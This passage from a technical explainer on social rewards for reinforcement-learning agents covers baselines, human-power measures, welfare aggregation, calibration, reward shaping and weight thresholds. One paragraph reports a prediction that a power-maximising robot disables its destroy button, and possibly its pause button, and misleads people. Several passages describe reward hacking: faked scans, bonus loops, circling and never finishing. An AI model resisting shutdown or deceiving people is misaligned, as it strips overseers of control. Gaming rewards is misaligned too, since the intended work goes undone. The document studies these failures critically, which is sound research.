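If the agent does nothing, the diner eats the sushi, so the imagined agent can never complete a sushi task. The task is worth 0 whether or not the real agent grabs the plate. A vase, by contrast, survives if the agent does nothing. With γ = 0.9, if both agents are five steps from completing a task with the vase, the task is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and its value drops to 0 if the real agent breaks the vase. The agent therefore has a reason to spare the vase but no reason to touch the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment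 no policy can earn more of this added reward than the baseline policy does.

The proof doesn't cover environments with chance events. Suppose a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't interfere on those occasions, and it shouldn't break the vase itself on the others. To get both right, the designer would have to compare the agent's behaviour with what would have happened on that particular occasion. A simulator can replay the same random events, but it's unclear how to do this in the real world.

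The baseline's starting point also matters. Suppose an agent opens the door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. If the designer restarts the baseline at every step, a broken vase is the default once the door is open, and the agent has no reason to close the door. If the baseline runs from the beginning, the door would have stayed shut and the vase would have survived, so the agent should close the door. But running the baseline from the beginning can reward an agent for undoing its own work. An agent that gets a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may put it back on the belt afterwards, because the vase would have fallen if the agent had done nothing.

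Where Krakovna and colleagues could compute the reward exactly, the agent trained with the baseline version caused no side effects and no interference. On the largest grid, where they needed a neural-network approximation, it caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the added reward.

Neither harm avoidance nor a do-nothing baseline can solve the warehouse problem. Suppose the order has a 0.40 chance of getting onto the truck in time if the robot doesn't help. Both methods cap the robot's credit at 0.40, so it earns the same social reward whether it helps fully, helps a little or just finishes its own task. It therefore finishes its own task. These methods suit a designer who wants an agent to do no harm, but a designer who wants it to help has to remove the cap and deal with interference in some other way.

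### Rewarding people's power to achieve their goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, reward an AI system, which they call a robot, for increasing what people are able to achieve. The robot never guesses what a person currently wants. It computes its reward as follows:

1. A goal is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. The designer supplies a wide range of possible goals.
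2. For each goal, the robot predicts how the person would act if they had it. The model assumes that people sometimes act from habit and sometimes make mistakes. It also assumes that they expect the worst from the robot unless it has committed itself to something better.
3. The robot combines this prediction with its own policy to get V(g), the probability that the person achieves goal g.
4. It adds these up across goals to get X = Σ V(g)^ζ. The person's power is log₂ X, in bits.
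5. It combines everyone into a single reward, U = −(Σ X^−ξ)^η, where the sum is over people.
6. It favours actions that lead to a high discounted sum of U over time, but with some randomness, so that it doesn't push a flawed measure to extremes.

Heitzig and Potham suggest setting the exponent ζ to 2, which gives more weight to goals a person can reach reliably. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has X = 1² + 1² = 2, or 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes of its own, can reach any of four goals with probability 0.5. That gives X = 4 × 0.5² = 1, or 0 bits.

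*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) shows that a person's power can be read as the log-probability of success when every goal is equally likely, plus a constant. With ζ = 1, maximising one person's power at a given moment therefore means maximising their average probability of success across the possible goals. If there is only one possible goal, it means maximising the probability of achieving that goal.

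Heitzig and Potham tested the measure in a small gridworld where a locked door separated a person from part of the grid. Every open cell was a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The reward can therefore produce a sequence of helpful steps without any information about the person's actual goal, though the test covered only one layout with one person.

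Most of the other predictions come from mathematical analysis of simple cases. The robot offers people a limited number of options, because people who make mistakes do worse when there are very many. The best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks the right one. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19. The robot also asks people to confirm their orders. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, it asks twice before obeying. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revises the theory to also count the delay in the round that succeeds, and the robot then asks only once.

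One less welcome prediction is that a robot with a pause button and a destroy button will usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. If it estimates that its help is very valuable, it may disable the pause button too. It may also mislead people about each other's behaviour when accurate beliefs would leave them worse off. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, because the robot causes them only when they increase total human power. That defence assumes that the robot measures power correctly, but people most need a destroy button when it measures power incorrectly.

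The measure also treats all goals as equally important. A choice between two colours of wallpaper is worth 1 bit, as is the choice of whether to have an operation. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a designer could weight the goals by how likely the person is to have them, and update the weights as the robot learns. Depending on the weights, the robot could range from empowering people whatever their goals to serving only the goal it has inferred, as an ordinary assistant does. A designer who already knows the goal, as in the warehouse, has little reason to use the full measure.

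### Combining people

When people disagree, the designer needs a rule for combining their interests. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, use a family of rules called power means:

W = ((u₁^q + … + u_N^q) / N)^(1/q)

Here u₁ to u_N are the utilities of N people. With q = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As q falls, people with low utility count for more. At q = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and at minus infinity only the worst-off person counts. Suppose one plan gives two people utilities of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. The first plan has the higher average, 5 to 4. The second has the higher geometric mean, 4 to 3, and is better for the worst-off person, 4 to 1.

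The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) relies on it. Harsanyi proved that if society's preferences over risky prospects follow the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Someone who prefers the worst-off rule has to reject one of these assumptions. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights or provide a way to compare people whose rewards are on different scales. Heitzig and Potham avoid the scale problem by using probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1.

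Their formula also protects people who have little power. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have two options each. The sum in step 5 is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and lower is better. If the robot leaves one person with a single option and gives the other 1,000, the sum rises to 1.001, so it won't make the trade. With three people, the protection fails because the sum starts at 1.5 and drops to 1.002 if one person loses their choice while the other two get 1,000 options each. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham prove that no gains to k others who start with the same power can outweigh the loss of a person's last binary choice if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person against a million others, ξ has to be about 20.

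A designer who wants high total welfare and some protection for individuals can set a floor on each person's welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise a weighted sum of welfare subject to such a floor, and show that this is equivalent to maximising an ordinary weighted sum with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. They computed the effects for 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. Maximising the sum without a floor left some of them worse off than if the model had picked answers at random. A floor prevented this but lowered average welfare, mostly because accommodating the preferences of a small number of people reduced everyone else's welfare.

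If designers don't choose a rule for combining people's preferences, their training method still produces one. Developers commonly train language models on many people's pooled comparisons of pairs of answers, without recording who preferred what. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, if utilities are linear in a fixed set of features and the training questions match those in use, the resulting model affects people's expected welfare exactly as if it picked one person at random for each question and followed their choice.

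This rule depends mainly on how many people prefer an answer, not on how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 90 people each gain 1 from an answer and 10 people each lose 20. The total is −110, yet if everyone votes consistently for what they prefer, the model gives that answer 90% of the time. Asking people how strongly they feel would help, but then they could exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that people have no incentive to lie when they vote on each question separately and report only which answer they prefer. A designer therefore has to trade off sensitivity to strong preferences against resistance to manipulation.

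### Where the estimates come from

All these rewards depend on predictions. Berdoz and Wattenhofer generate possible outcomes with a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and have a random panel of people rate them. A panel of fixed size is enough to estimate the average, however large the population is. But a panel works badly for the worst-off rule, because a random 1,000 people out of a million will leave out the single worst-off person 99.9% of the time.

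The demands on the world model are severe. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a policy within ε of the best achievable long-run welfare exists if the model's error, for every state and action, is less than

ε² · (1 − γ)⁴ / (8 · R²)

where R is the range of possible long-run welfare and the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Take γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of a tenth of the range. The limit is then 0.000000125. If an event really has a probability of 50%, a model that puts it at 50.03% is already over the limit. A less accurate model might still lead to good decisions, but the theorem no longer guarantees them.

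Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore suggest a more modest use. Any other system can propose actions, and the world model and panel are used only to block those that might lead to a state from which no policy could achieve acceptable welfare. The required safety margin grows with the model's error, so a system with a poor enough model blocks every action.

When the others are artificial agents with visible rewards, a designer can track how well each is doing. Hughes and colleagues keep a running total that shrinks by a fixed factor at every step and then adds the latest reward, a method Mohamed and colleagues adopt. The total measures how an agent has fared recently, but not what would happen to it under a different action. *Be Considerate* proposes getting its value functions from observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but leaves open how to make them realistic.

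In records of past behaviour, helping may be correlated with success without causing it. The cleanest remedy is to choose the action at random in some trials where mistakes do little harm, and compare the results.

### Checking calibration

An estimator is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the goal is achieved. When it predicts 0.90, the goal should be achieved about 90% of the time. Suppose the warehouse estimator predicts 0.90 for helping fully on 200 occasions, and the order gets on the truck in time on 150 of them, a rate of 0.75. If the estimate of 0.70 for helping a little is right, helping fully is still better, but the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05, which also changes how large the weight must be.

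The designer should check the estimator's calibration separately for each action and each affected group, because an estimator can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong for some of them. An estimator that predicts the average success rate for every action is perfectly calibrated overall, but it can't help the agent choose between actions. Similarly, if an estimator predicts 0.80 for every customer when the true rate is 0.90 for three-quarters of them and 0.50 for the rest, its average is correct, but the second group will get much worse service than the designer thinks.

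The estimates should also be checked specifically for the actions the agent chooses. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, even if the errors average out across all actions. Training can make this worse if the agent learns to exploit the estimator's errors. Heitzig and Potham warn of a related danger, "wishful thinking", in which flaws in training produce a convenient but inaccurate model of what people can do.

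Small differences in goal probability take many trials to confirm. If action X has a goal probability of 0.90 and action Y has one of 0.85, a designer needs about 350 random trials of each for the gap to reach just twice its standard error. With less data, it makes sense to treat the two as tied on goal probability and compare their other effects, which here favor Y.

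## Choosing the form of the social reward

Once a designer can estimate how each action affects others, they have to decide what to reward. Two rewards meant to serve the same goal may need different information, and may give the agent different ways to earn reward without helping anyone. Potential-based shaping, a popular kind of added reward, can't change which action a fully trained agent chooses.

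### Five forms

An action bonus is a fixed number of points for a named action. An outcome bonus is a fixed number of points for achieving the social goal. A prediction bonus is proportional to the estimated probability that the chosen action will achieve that goal. A reward share gives the agent a fraction of what other agents earn. The agent receives a conditional bonus only when its behaviour and the results of that behaviour pass a set of tests.

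| Form | What the designer must know | How the agent can exploit it | Noise in the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action bonus | Which action is right in each situation | Take the action when it does no good | Very low |
| Outcome bonus | Whether the goal was achieved | Fake the signs of success | High |
| Prediction bonus | The goal probability of each action | Seek out overestimates | Low |
| Reward share | What others earn | Raise others' scores in ways they don't value | High, and higher with more agents |
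| Conditional bonus | Whether each condition holds | Meet the conditions without helping | High if the conditions rarely hold |

*Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) uses action bonuses in a simulated pandemic. An agent gains 0.5 points for following the norm that infected agents stay out of public places, loses 0.5 for breaking it, and gains 1 for achieving a goal of its own. Agents judge compliance by how ill others look, and a mildly ill agent looks healthy 30% of the time, so the points sometimes reward the wrong conduct. In the warehouse, a robot with a bonus for helping the second robot would collect it even when the second robot was on schedule.

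In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox advises designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." An outcome bonus follows this advice. The designer needs only a reliable sign of success, such as a scan when the parcel enters the truck. But if the robot can scan a parcel without loading it, it may learn to do that instead.

With a reward share, the designer doesn't have to define a goal. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe a version for agents that act at the same time. At every step, the acting agent gets its own reward plus a fraction of each other agent's expected reward, averaged over the designer's guesses about that agent's reward function. In their example, a worker takes a tool from a shed and carries it for the whole shift, long after finishing with it. A worker with a share of the others' rewards has a reason to return the tool.

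A reward share also passes on any flaws in the other agents' rewards. If the second robot earns a point per scan, the first may help it scan the same parcel twice. The share also changes with everything that happens to the other agents, most of which the agent didn't cause. Difference rewards, which a later section covers, remove much of this noise.

### Paying for the result or for the prediction

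If the predictions are correct, outcome bonuses and prediction bonuses are worth the same on average. Let G be 1 if the goal is achieved and 0 if it isn't, and let w be the weight. The expected outcome bonus for action a is

E[w · G | a] = w · (p(a) · 1 + (1 − p(a)) · 0) = w · p(a)

which is what a prediction bonus pays when its estimate equals p(a). Knox makes the same point about games: if winning is worth 1 and losing 0, the expected return is the probability of winning.

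The robot needs far fewer tries to learn from a prediction bonus than from an outcome bonus. With a weight of 20 in the warehouse (the next section explains how to choose it), the expected totals are 18 for the robot's own task, 22 for helping a little and 23 for helping fully. With a prediction bonus, the robot gets exactly 22 or 23 each time, so one try of each shows which is better. With an outcome bonus, helping fully gives a total of 25 or 5, and helping a little gives 28 or 8. The robot then needs about 480 tries of each before the 1-point gap reaches twice its standard error.

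The noisy signal has the advantage of being right on average. If the estimator wrongly gives helping fully a goal probability of 0.80, the total for that action drops to 21, and more experience with the prediction bonus will not correct the error. A designer can get some of both advantages by basing the bonus on predictions and using the recorded outcomes to keep the estimator accurate.

Delay also reduces the value of an outcome bonus. If the truck leaves ten steps after the robot chooses and the discount factor is 0.9, a bonus of 20 is worth only about 7 at the time of the choice, and helping fully no longer gives the highest return. To make the two forms equivalent, the designer has to discount the prediction in the same way or enlarge the outcome bonus.

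### Why potential-based shaping can't change the choice

Designers often add rewards for progress just to make learning faster, and they don't want the agent to end up behaving differently. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this is safe. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

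F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After N steps, only two terms remain:

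γ^N · Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the agent runs forever, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then the first of these terms shrinks to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends on the agent's starting state, not its actions.

The same argument works from any state s and for any first action a. The new Q-value is therefore

Q_new(s, a) = Q_old(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action is still the best.

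In the warehouse, suppose γ is 0.9 and the current state has a potential of 4. Helping fully leads to a state with a potential of 10, and the robot's own task leads to a state with a potential of 0. Helping immediately adds 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 points, while the robot's own task adds 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4, so helping has an immediate advantage of 9 points. The extra rewards from the high-potential state onwards cancel this advantage, because they add up to −10, which is discounted to −9 at the time of the choice. The total extra reward is therefore −4 for both actions. The Q-values of 10, 8 and 5 each fall by 4 to 6, 4 and 1, so the robot still stocks its shelves.

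Potential-based shaping therefore can't make an agent give up its individually optimal action. A larger weight doesn't help, because a potential multiplied by a weight is just another potential. A more accurate potential doesn't help either, because, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out, the result holds whether or not the potential is correct. The robot would still ignore the order even if Φ were the exact goal probability multiplied by a million.

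Ng and colleagues also prove the converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling may alter the best policy. Bahrpeyma (2026) cautions in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that other forms can still leave the best policy unchanged in particular environments, though none is guaranteed to do so in all of them. A social reward is meant to change the best policy, so it cannot be potential-based, and the designer still has to check that it changes the policy in the intended way.

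Shaping does change the start of learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose initial Q-values include the potentials. The potential works like a first guess, which experience later corrects. Bahrpeyma notes that the proof is for learners that keep a table of Q-values and shouldn't be assumed to hold for neural networks.

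The cancellation is also easy to break by accident. If the designer uses an estimator as the potential and keeps improving it during training, each step has to use the old state's potential from when the agent left it and the new state's potential from when the agent reached it. Many training systems store past steps and reuse them, and Bahrpeyma warns that the terms no longer cancel if the system recalculates the new state's potential but keeps the old figure for the previous state. The terms also fail to cancel in Tzeng and colleagues' method, where agents treat a hint from another agent as a shaping reward but multiply only the γΦ(s′) part by the probability that the hint is right. The sum then depends on the whole path, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

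### Shaping with several learners

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends the result to games. If the policies of all the other agents are fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary decision problem. Shaping changes its total reward by −Φ(s₀) whatever policy it follows, so its best response to the others does not change. This holds for every agent, so shaping neither removes nor creates Nash equilibria, and in a single round Bill and Rose would still keep their caps.

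When a game has several equilibria, shaping can affect which one the learners reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game where the first agent chooses between a safe route worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky route, the agents get 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they don't. Devlin and Kudenko ran each version 100 times.

| Extra reward | Where the agents ended up |
|---|---|
| None | The 10-point equilibrium 72% of the time |
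| Potential that favours matching | The 10-point equilibrium 100% of the time |
| Potential that favours a mismatch | The safe 9-point equilibrium |
| Ordinary bonuses, the largest for a mismatch | The mismatch, at −10 |

The misleading potential lost the agents a point but couldn't make them settle on a mismatch, because a mismatch isn't an equilibrium of the original game. The ordinary bonuses could, because they changed which outcomes were equilibria.

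In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, shaping can encourage cooperation when cooperating is already in the agent's interest. In *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008) used a version where each player receives 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 4 for defecting against a cooperator. They took their potentials from the Pavlov strategy, which cooperates whenever both players made the same choice in the last round. Against an ordinary learner, the shaped agent averaged 2.25 in its 25th-percentile run, versus 1.51 for an unshaped agent. The medians were almost identical, so shaping mainly prevented bad runs.

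When paired with a partner that always cooperates, the shaped agent scored about 3.97 a round, the same as the unshaped agent, which means it had learned to defect almost every time. The potential favoured cooperation, but defection was the best response to this partner.

### What happens at the end of an episode

Training often runs in episodes that stop after a set time or when the agent reaches a final state. The term γ^N · Φ(s_N) then doesn't shrink to zero, and it can change the agent's choice. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The agent should prefer the first, but with shaping it prefers the second whenever γ is above about 0.10.

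Researchers who want to leave the policy unchanged set the potential of every final state to zero. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. The last step must not add any potential because no later step would subtract it.

The designer of a social reward needs the leftover term. Let Φ be the current probability of reaching the goal, with no discounting, so that the agent gains points whenever Φ rises and loses points whenever it falls. Suppose the order starts with a 0.40 chance of getting on the truck and the robot's help raises this to 0.90. At the end, the probability is 1 if the order gets on the truck and 0 if it doesn't.

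| | Order makes the truck | Order misses the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Robot helps | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Episode ends | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Total | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Total if the final potential is zero | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The totals in the third row differ by 1. In general, the total is G − p₀, where p₀ is the goal probability at the start. This is an outcome bonus minus a constant, so it has the same effect on the robot's choice as the bonus alone, but the robot gets most of the feedback when it helps. In the last row, the total is the same whatever happens, so the robot has no reason to help. A designer who follows the standard advice about final states will therefore remove the social incentive, perhaps without noticing.

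*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) also leaves final potentials above zero on purpose, but to speed up learning. In a task where the only reward is for reaching a goal, setting them to zero gives every failed attempt the same total reward, however close it came. Leaving them above zero avoids this, but the agent may learn a different policy.

The end of an episode matters in games too. When Grześ stops Devlin and Kudenko's matching game after two steps and gives the mismatch state a large enough potential, a mismatch becomes a Nash equilibrium.

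### Loops and episodes that never end

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm tried to teach an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal by giving it extra reward for progress, a method called shaping. The agent learned to ride in circles, because it earned reward for riding towards the goal and lost none for riding away. Ng and colleagues trace well-known failures of shaping to rewards that aren't potential-based.

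Knox describes a simpler case, in which an agent on a grid gets 1 point for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. The agent can earn points forever by stepping back and forth, but it stops earning them if it reaches the goal. Similarly, a warehouse robot that gets a bonus for each parcel it brings to the second robot could collect the bonus repeatedly by taking a parcel away and bringing it back. If the robot gets a prediction bonus at every step, it can keep collecting it by standing still while the goal probability is 0.90. To prevent this, the designer can give the bonus once per order, or add reward when the goal probability rises and subtract reward when it falls.

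With discounting, the robot can still gain reward by looping, even if drops in the goal probability are penalized. Suppose it raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.90 and then lets it drop back. It gains 0.5 and loses 0.5 a step later, but with γ = 0.9 the loss counts as only 0.45. The robot gains 0.05 on the first loop and can repeat it. Using γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead of the plain difference removes this gain. Individual steps in a loop may still earn points, as Bahrpeyma notes, but the agent gains nothing overall from completing the loop.

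A penalty at the end may also lead an agent to avoid finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove by contradiction that this cannot happen under the conditions given in the previous section. If the best policy had some chance of never finishing, its expected total reward would be minus infinity, because there is no discounting and the agent's own reward is negative at every step. A policy that is certain to finish has a finite expected total, so it would be better.

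Discounting can change whether an agent finishes its task. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step, and finishing its task leaves others with prospects worth −20. Without discounting, finishing at once gives it −21, and every further step makes the total worse. With γ = 0.9, finishing at once gives it −1 − 0.9 × 20 = −19, while carrying on forever gives it −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10, so the robot never finishes.

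The proposition also assumes that the social reward arrives only at the end. An agent that receives a share of other agents' rewards at every step may gain by staying active, even if its own reward is negative. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest a variant in which the agent keeps receiving its share until all the other agents have finished too, so it doesn't lose these rewards by completing its own task.

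### A conditional bonus in an energy market

In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) study software agents that decide when to run household appliances. Electricity costs more when demand is high, so each household's choice affects what the others pay. The researchers first trained each agent to reduce only its own household's costs. With six households, the highest cost over 130 test days was more than double the highest under the best central schedule.

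In the smallest example, two households both want to run a 5-kilowatt appliance for ten hours, starting at the same time. If they both do, each pays $500. If one moves to the other half of the day, each pays $250 for electricity, but the household that moves also suffers $300 of inconvenience, which brings its cost to $550. Their combined cost falls from $1,000 to $800, but the household that moves is $50 worse off, so neither moves. If they took turns moving, each would pay an average of $400 a day.

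Perera and colleagues add a bonus for cooperation that seems to be mutual. They describe three conditions, but their algorithm tests four:

- The agent paid a "cost of cooperation", meaning that its cost was higher than it would have been under its best response to the others' demand.
- The price for the others was below its recent average.
- The agent's own cost was below its recent average.
- That average had itself fallen since the last checkpoint.

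If all four hold, the bonus is

I = Ω · (cost of cooperation) / (agent's total cost)

where Ω is a large constant. Suppose the two households take turns over two days. Each has a cost of cooperation of $50 on the day it moves and a total cost of $550 + $250 = $800. With Ω = 1,500, the value in the simplest learning experiment, the bonus is about 94. The algorithm then gives the bonus 99% of the weight and the agent's actual cost 1%.

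Rewarding the cost of cooperation would be dangerous without the other conditions, since an agent could earn more by making bigger and more pointless sacrifices. Requiring costs to fall for both sides makes this harder, but it doesn't prove that the agent caused the fall. A scheduling mistake on a day when demand happened to be low could still earn a bonus. The advantage is that an agent needs to know only total demand and prices, so no household has to reveal its preferences.

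Perera and colleagues reduce the problem to a two-player game to see when cooperation emerges. If both players run their appliances at the preferred time, each has a cost of 1. If only one moves to another time, that player's cost is 1 + p and the other's is 0, where p is between 0 and 1. If both move, each has a cost of 2 + p. After each round, the game continues with probability δ, and taking turns benefits both players only if p is below δ.

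The researchers simulated populations in which lower-cost strategies spread, using 1,000 random starting points and p = 0.5. With δ = 0.51 and no bonus, most populations ended up running everything at the preferred time. With a bonus of Ω = 100, they ended up taking turns, which reduced the average cost by about 25%, from 1 to (0 + 1.5) / 2 = 0.75.

The results of the learning experiments were consistent with this. Two agents with one appliance each began to alternate, and their total cost fell. With two appliances each, the game had a good equilibrium and a bad one, and the bonus helped the agents reach the good one more often. The paper doesn't report how many runs these results come from.

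Perera and colleagues say that the bonus leaves the game's pure equilibria unchanged and makes the cooperative ones easier to reach. By their own formulas, this is true only when δ is above p. With δ = 0.3 and p = 0.5, the player that moves first when they take turns has an average cost of 1.5 / 1.3 ≈ 1.15, compared with 1 if nobody cooperated. Taking turns isn't an equilibrium of the original game, but it becomes one with the bonus. In this case, the bonus does more than help the agents coordinate, because it makes one of them accept a real loss.

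How the benefit is split matters to households deciding whether to use such an agent. Perera and colleagues found that when only one side had the bonus, both sides had lower costs than they would have without it, but the side without the bonus gained more when δ was low. With δ = 0.51 and p = 0.5, an agent that moves first has an average cost of 0.99 and its partner's is 0.51, so the partner gets nearly all the benefit. Perera and colleagues conclude that adopters aren't structurally penalised, but if δ is below p, an adopter that always moves first has a higher cost than it would without any cooperation.

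## How large the social reward must be

When the social reward is proportional to goal probability, the warehouse robot scores each action a as r(a) + w · p(a), where r(a) is its own reward, p(a) is the goal probability and w is the weight. With a small weight it keeps stocking shelves, and with a large enough weight it helps fully. The designer can calculate the weight at which it switches.

### The threshold weight

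Call the socially best action a*. The robot prefers it to a rival action a if

r(a*) + w · p(a*) > r(a) + w · p(a)

Moving the weight to one side gives

w > (r(a) − r(a*)) / (p(a*) − p(a))

The numerator is the own reward the robot gives up by taking a* instead of the rival, and the denominator is the goal probability it gains. The robot takes a* only if the weight is large enough for a* to beat every rival, so the threshold weight is the largest of these fractions.

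In the warehouse, a* is C, helping fully. Compared with A, the robot's own task, C gives up 5 points and raises the goal probability by 0.50, a ratio of 10. Compared with B, helping a little, C gives up 3 points and raises the goal probability by 0.20, a ratio of 15. The threshold weight is the larger ratio, 15.

The weight must be large enough for C to beat B as well as A, the individually optimal action. C beats A at any weight above 10, but at a weight of 12 the totals are 14.8 for A, 16.4 for B and 15.8 for C, so the robot chooses B and helps only a little. C needs a larger weight to beat B because B achieves much of the goal while giving up little individual reward.

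| Weight | A: own task | B: help a little | C: help fully | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 | A |
| 5 | 12 | 11.5 | 9.5 | A |
| 10 | 14 | 15 | 14 | B |
| 15 | 16 | 18.5 | 18.5 | B or C |
| 20 | 18 | 22 | 23 | C |

A and B tie at a weight of 2 / 0.30 ≈ 6.67. The robot chooses A when the weight is below 6.67, B when it is between 6.67 and 15, and C when it is above 15.

A robot with a weight of 20 acts as if getting the order onto the truck were worth 20 points of shelf-stocking. If the order is really worth only 12 points, the robot should help only a little, and a designer who raises the weight to get C is making a mistake. A surprisingly high threshold is therefore a reason to ask whether the socially best action is worth the shelf-stocking the robot gives up.

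The threshold of 15 applies to one situation. A robot that faces many situations needs a weight above the highest threshold. That weight may no longer be enough if the robot's own rewards later rise, which is a problem for testing. The delayed outcome bonus in the previous section arrives ten steps after the choice, which raises the threshold to 15 / 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 43.

### A fixed bonus on one action

If the designer gives a fixed bonus only for C, it must exceed 5 points, because C then has to beat A's 10 points and B's 8, and neither of those gets a bonus. If the reward is instead proportional to goal probability, C receives a reward of 13.5 points at the threshold. Most of that is needed to offset the 10.5 points that B also receives.

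The fixed bonus is smaller but less flexible. Suppose a blocked aisle makes it impossible to help fully. A robot with a bonus for C returns to its own task, which earns 10, because helping a little earns only 8. With a proportional reward and a weight of 16, helping a little earns 19.2 and its own task earns 16.4, so the robot still helps as much as it can. Once the order is sure to make the truck, the proportional reward is the same for every action, so the robot returns to its own task, whereas a fixed bonus would still reward unneeded help.

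### When the estimates are wrong

The designer calculates the weight from estimated probabilities, and the threshold is sensitive to errors in them because it divides by a difference. Suppose each estimate may be wrong by up to e in either direction. In the worst case, the estimate for C is too high and the estimate for its rival is too low, and the true gap is smaller by 2e. To guarantee C, the designer needs

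w > (r(a) − r(a*)) / (p(a*) − p(a) − 2e)

for every rival. With e = 0.05, the gap between C and B could be as small as 0.10, so the weight must exceed 3 / 0.10 = 30. The ratio for A rises only from 10 to 12.5, because its gap is much larger to begin with.

With e = 0.10, the gap between B and C could be zero, and then no weight guarantees that the agent chooses C. With larger errors, B might be the better action. Raising the weight doesn't help, since it multiplies the error along with the estimate. The designer needs to run more trials of the two actions or accept either one.

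In the earlier example of the overconfident estimator, the true gap between helping fully and helping a little was only 0.05, so the threshold is 60. If the designer had set the weight at 20 and rewarded actual outcomes, the robot would settle on B.

Errors in the agent's own reward also matter, but less. If each of these rewards can be off by half a point, C might give up 4 points relative to B instead of 3, so the guarantee at e = 0.05 requires a weight above 40.

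### Too much weight

Choosing a very large weight because of this uncertainty can cause problems, as an experiment by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues shows. Two agents in a gridworld must each make a box and leave. Each needs wood, a hammer and a key to the factory, but there is only one key. The first agent learns, and receives its own reward plus a share of the second agent's. The second agent follows a fixed policy, and if the key is missing, it waits near the exit for the first agent to return the key.

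Each agent loses 1 point per step. Here the second agent's expected reward replaces goal probability, and the weight is the share the first agent receives.

| Weight | What the first agent does | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 1/90 to 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

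The threshold formula reproduces both changes. By returning the key, the first agent loses 1 point and the second gains 90, so the behaviour changes at a weight of 1/90. By waiting instead, the first agent gives up another 8 points and the second gains another 8, so the next change comes at 8/8 = 1. Here too, the threshold for the most generous option comes from comparing it with the middle one. Comparing waiting only with leaving with the key, a loss of 9 points for a gain of 98, would give a weight of about 0.09.

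Nearly any positive weight captures the whole 89-point benefit. Raising the weight above 1 only moves 8 points from one agent to the other. It could easily lower their combined total instead, because an agent with a weight of 5 will give up nearly 5 points of its own to save the other agent 1 point.

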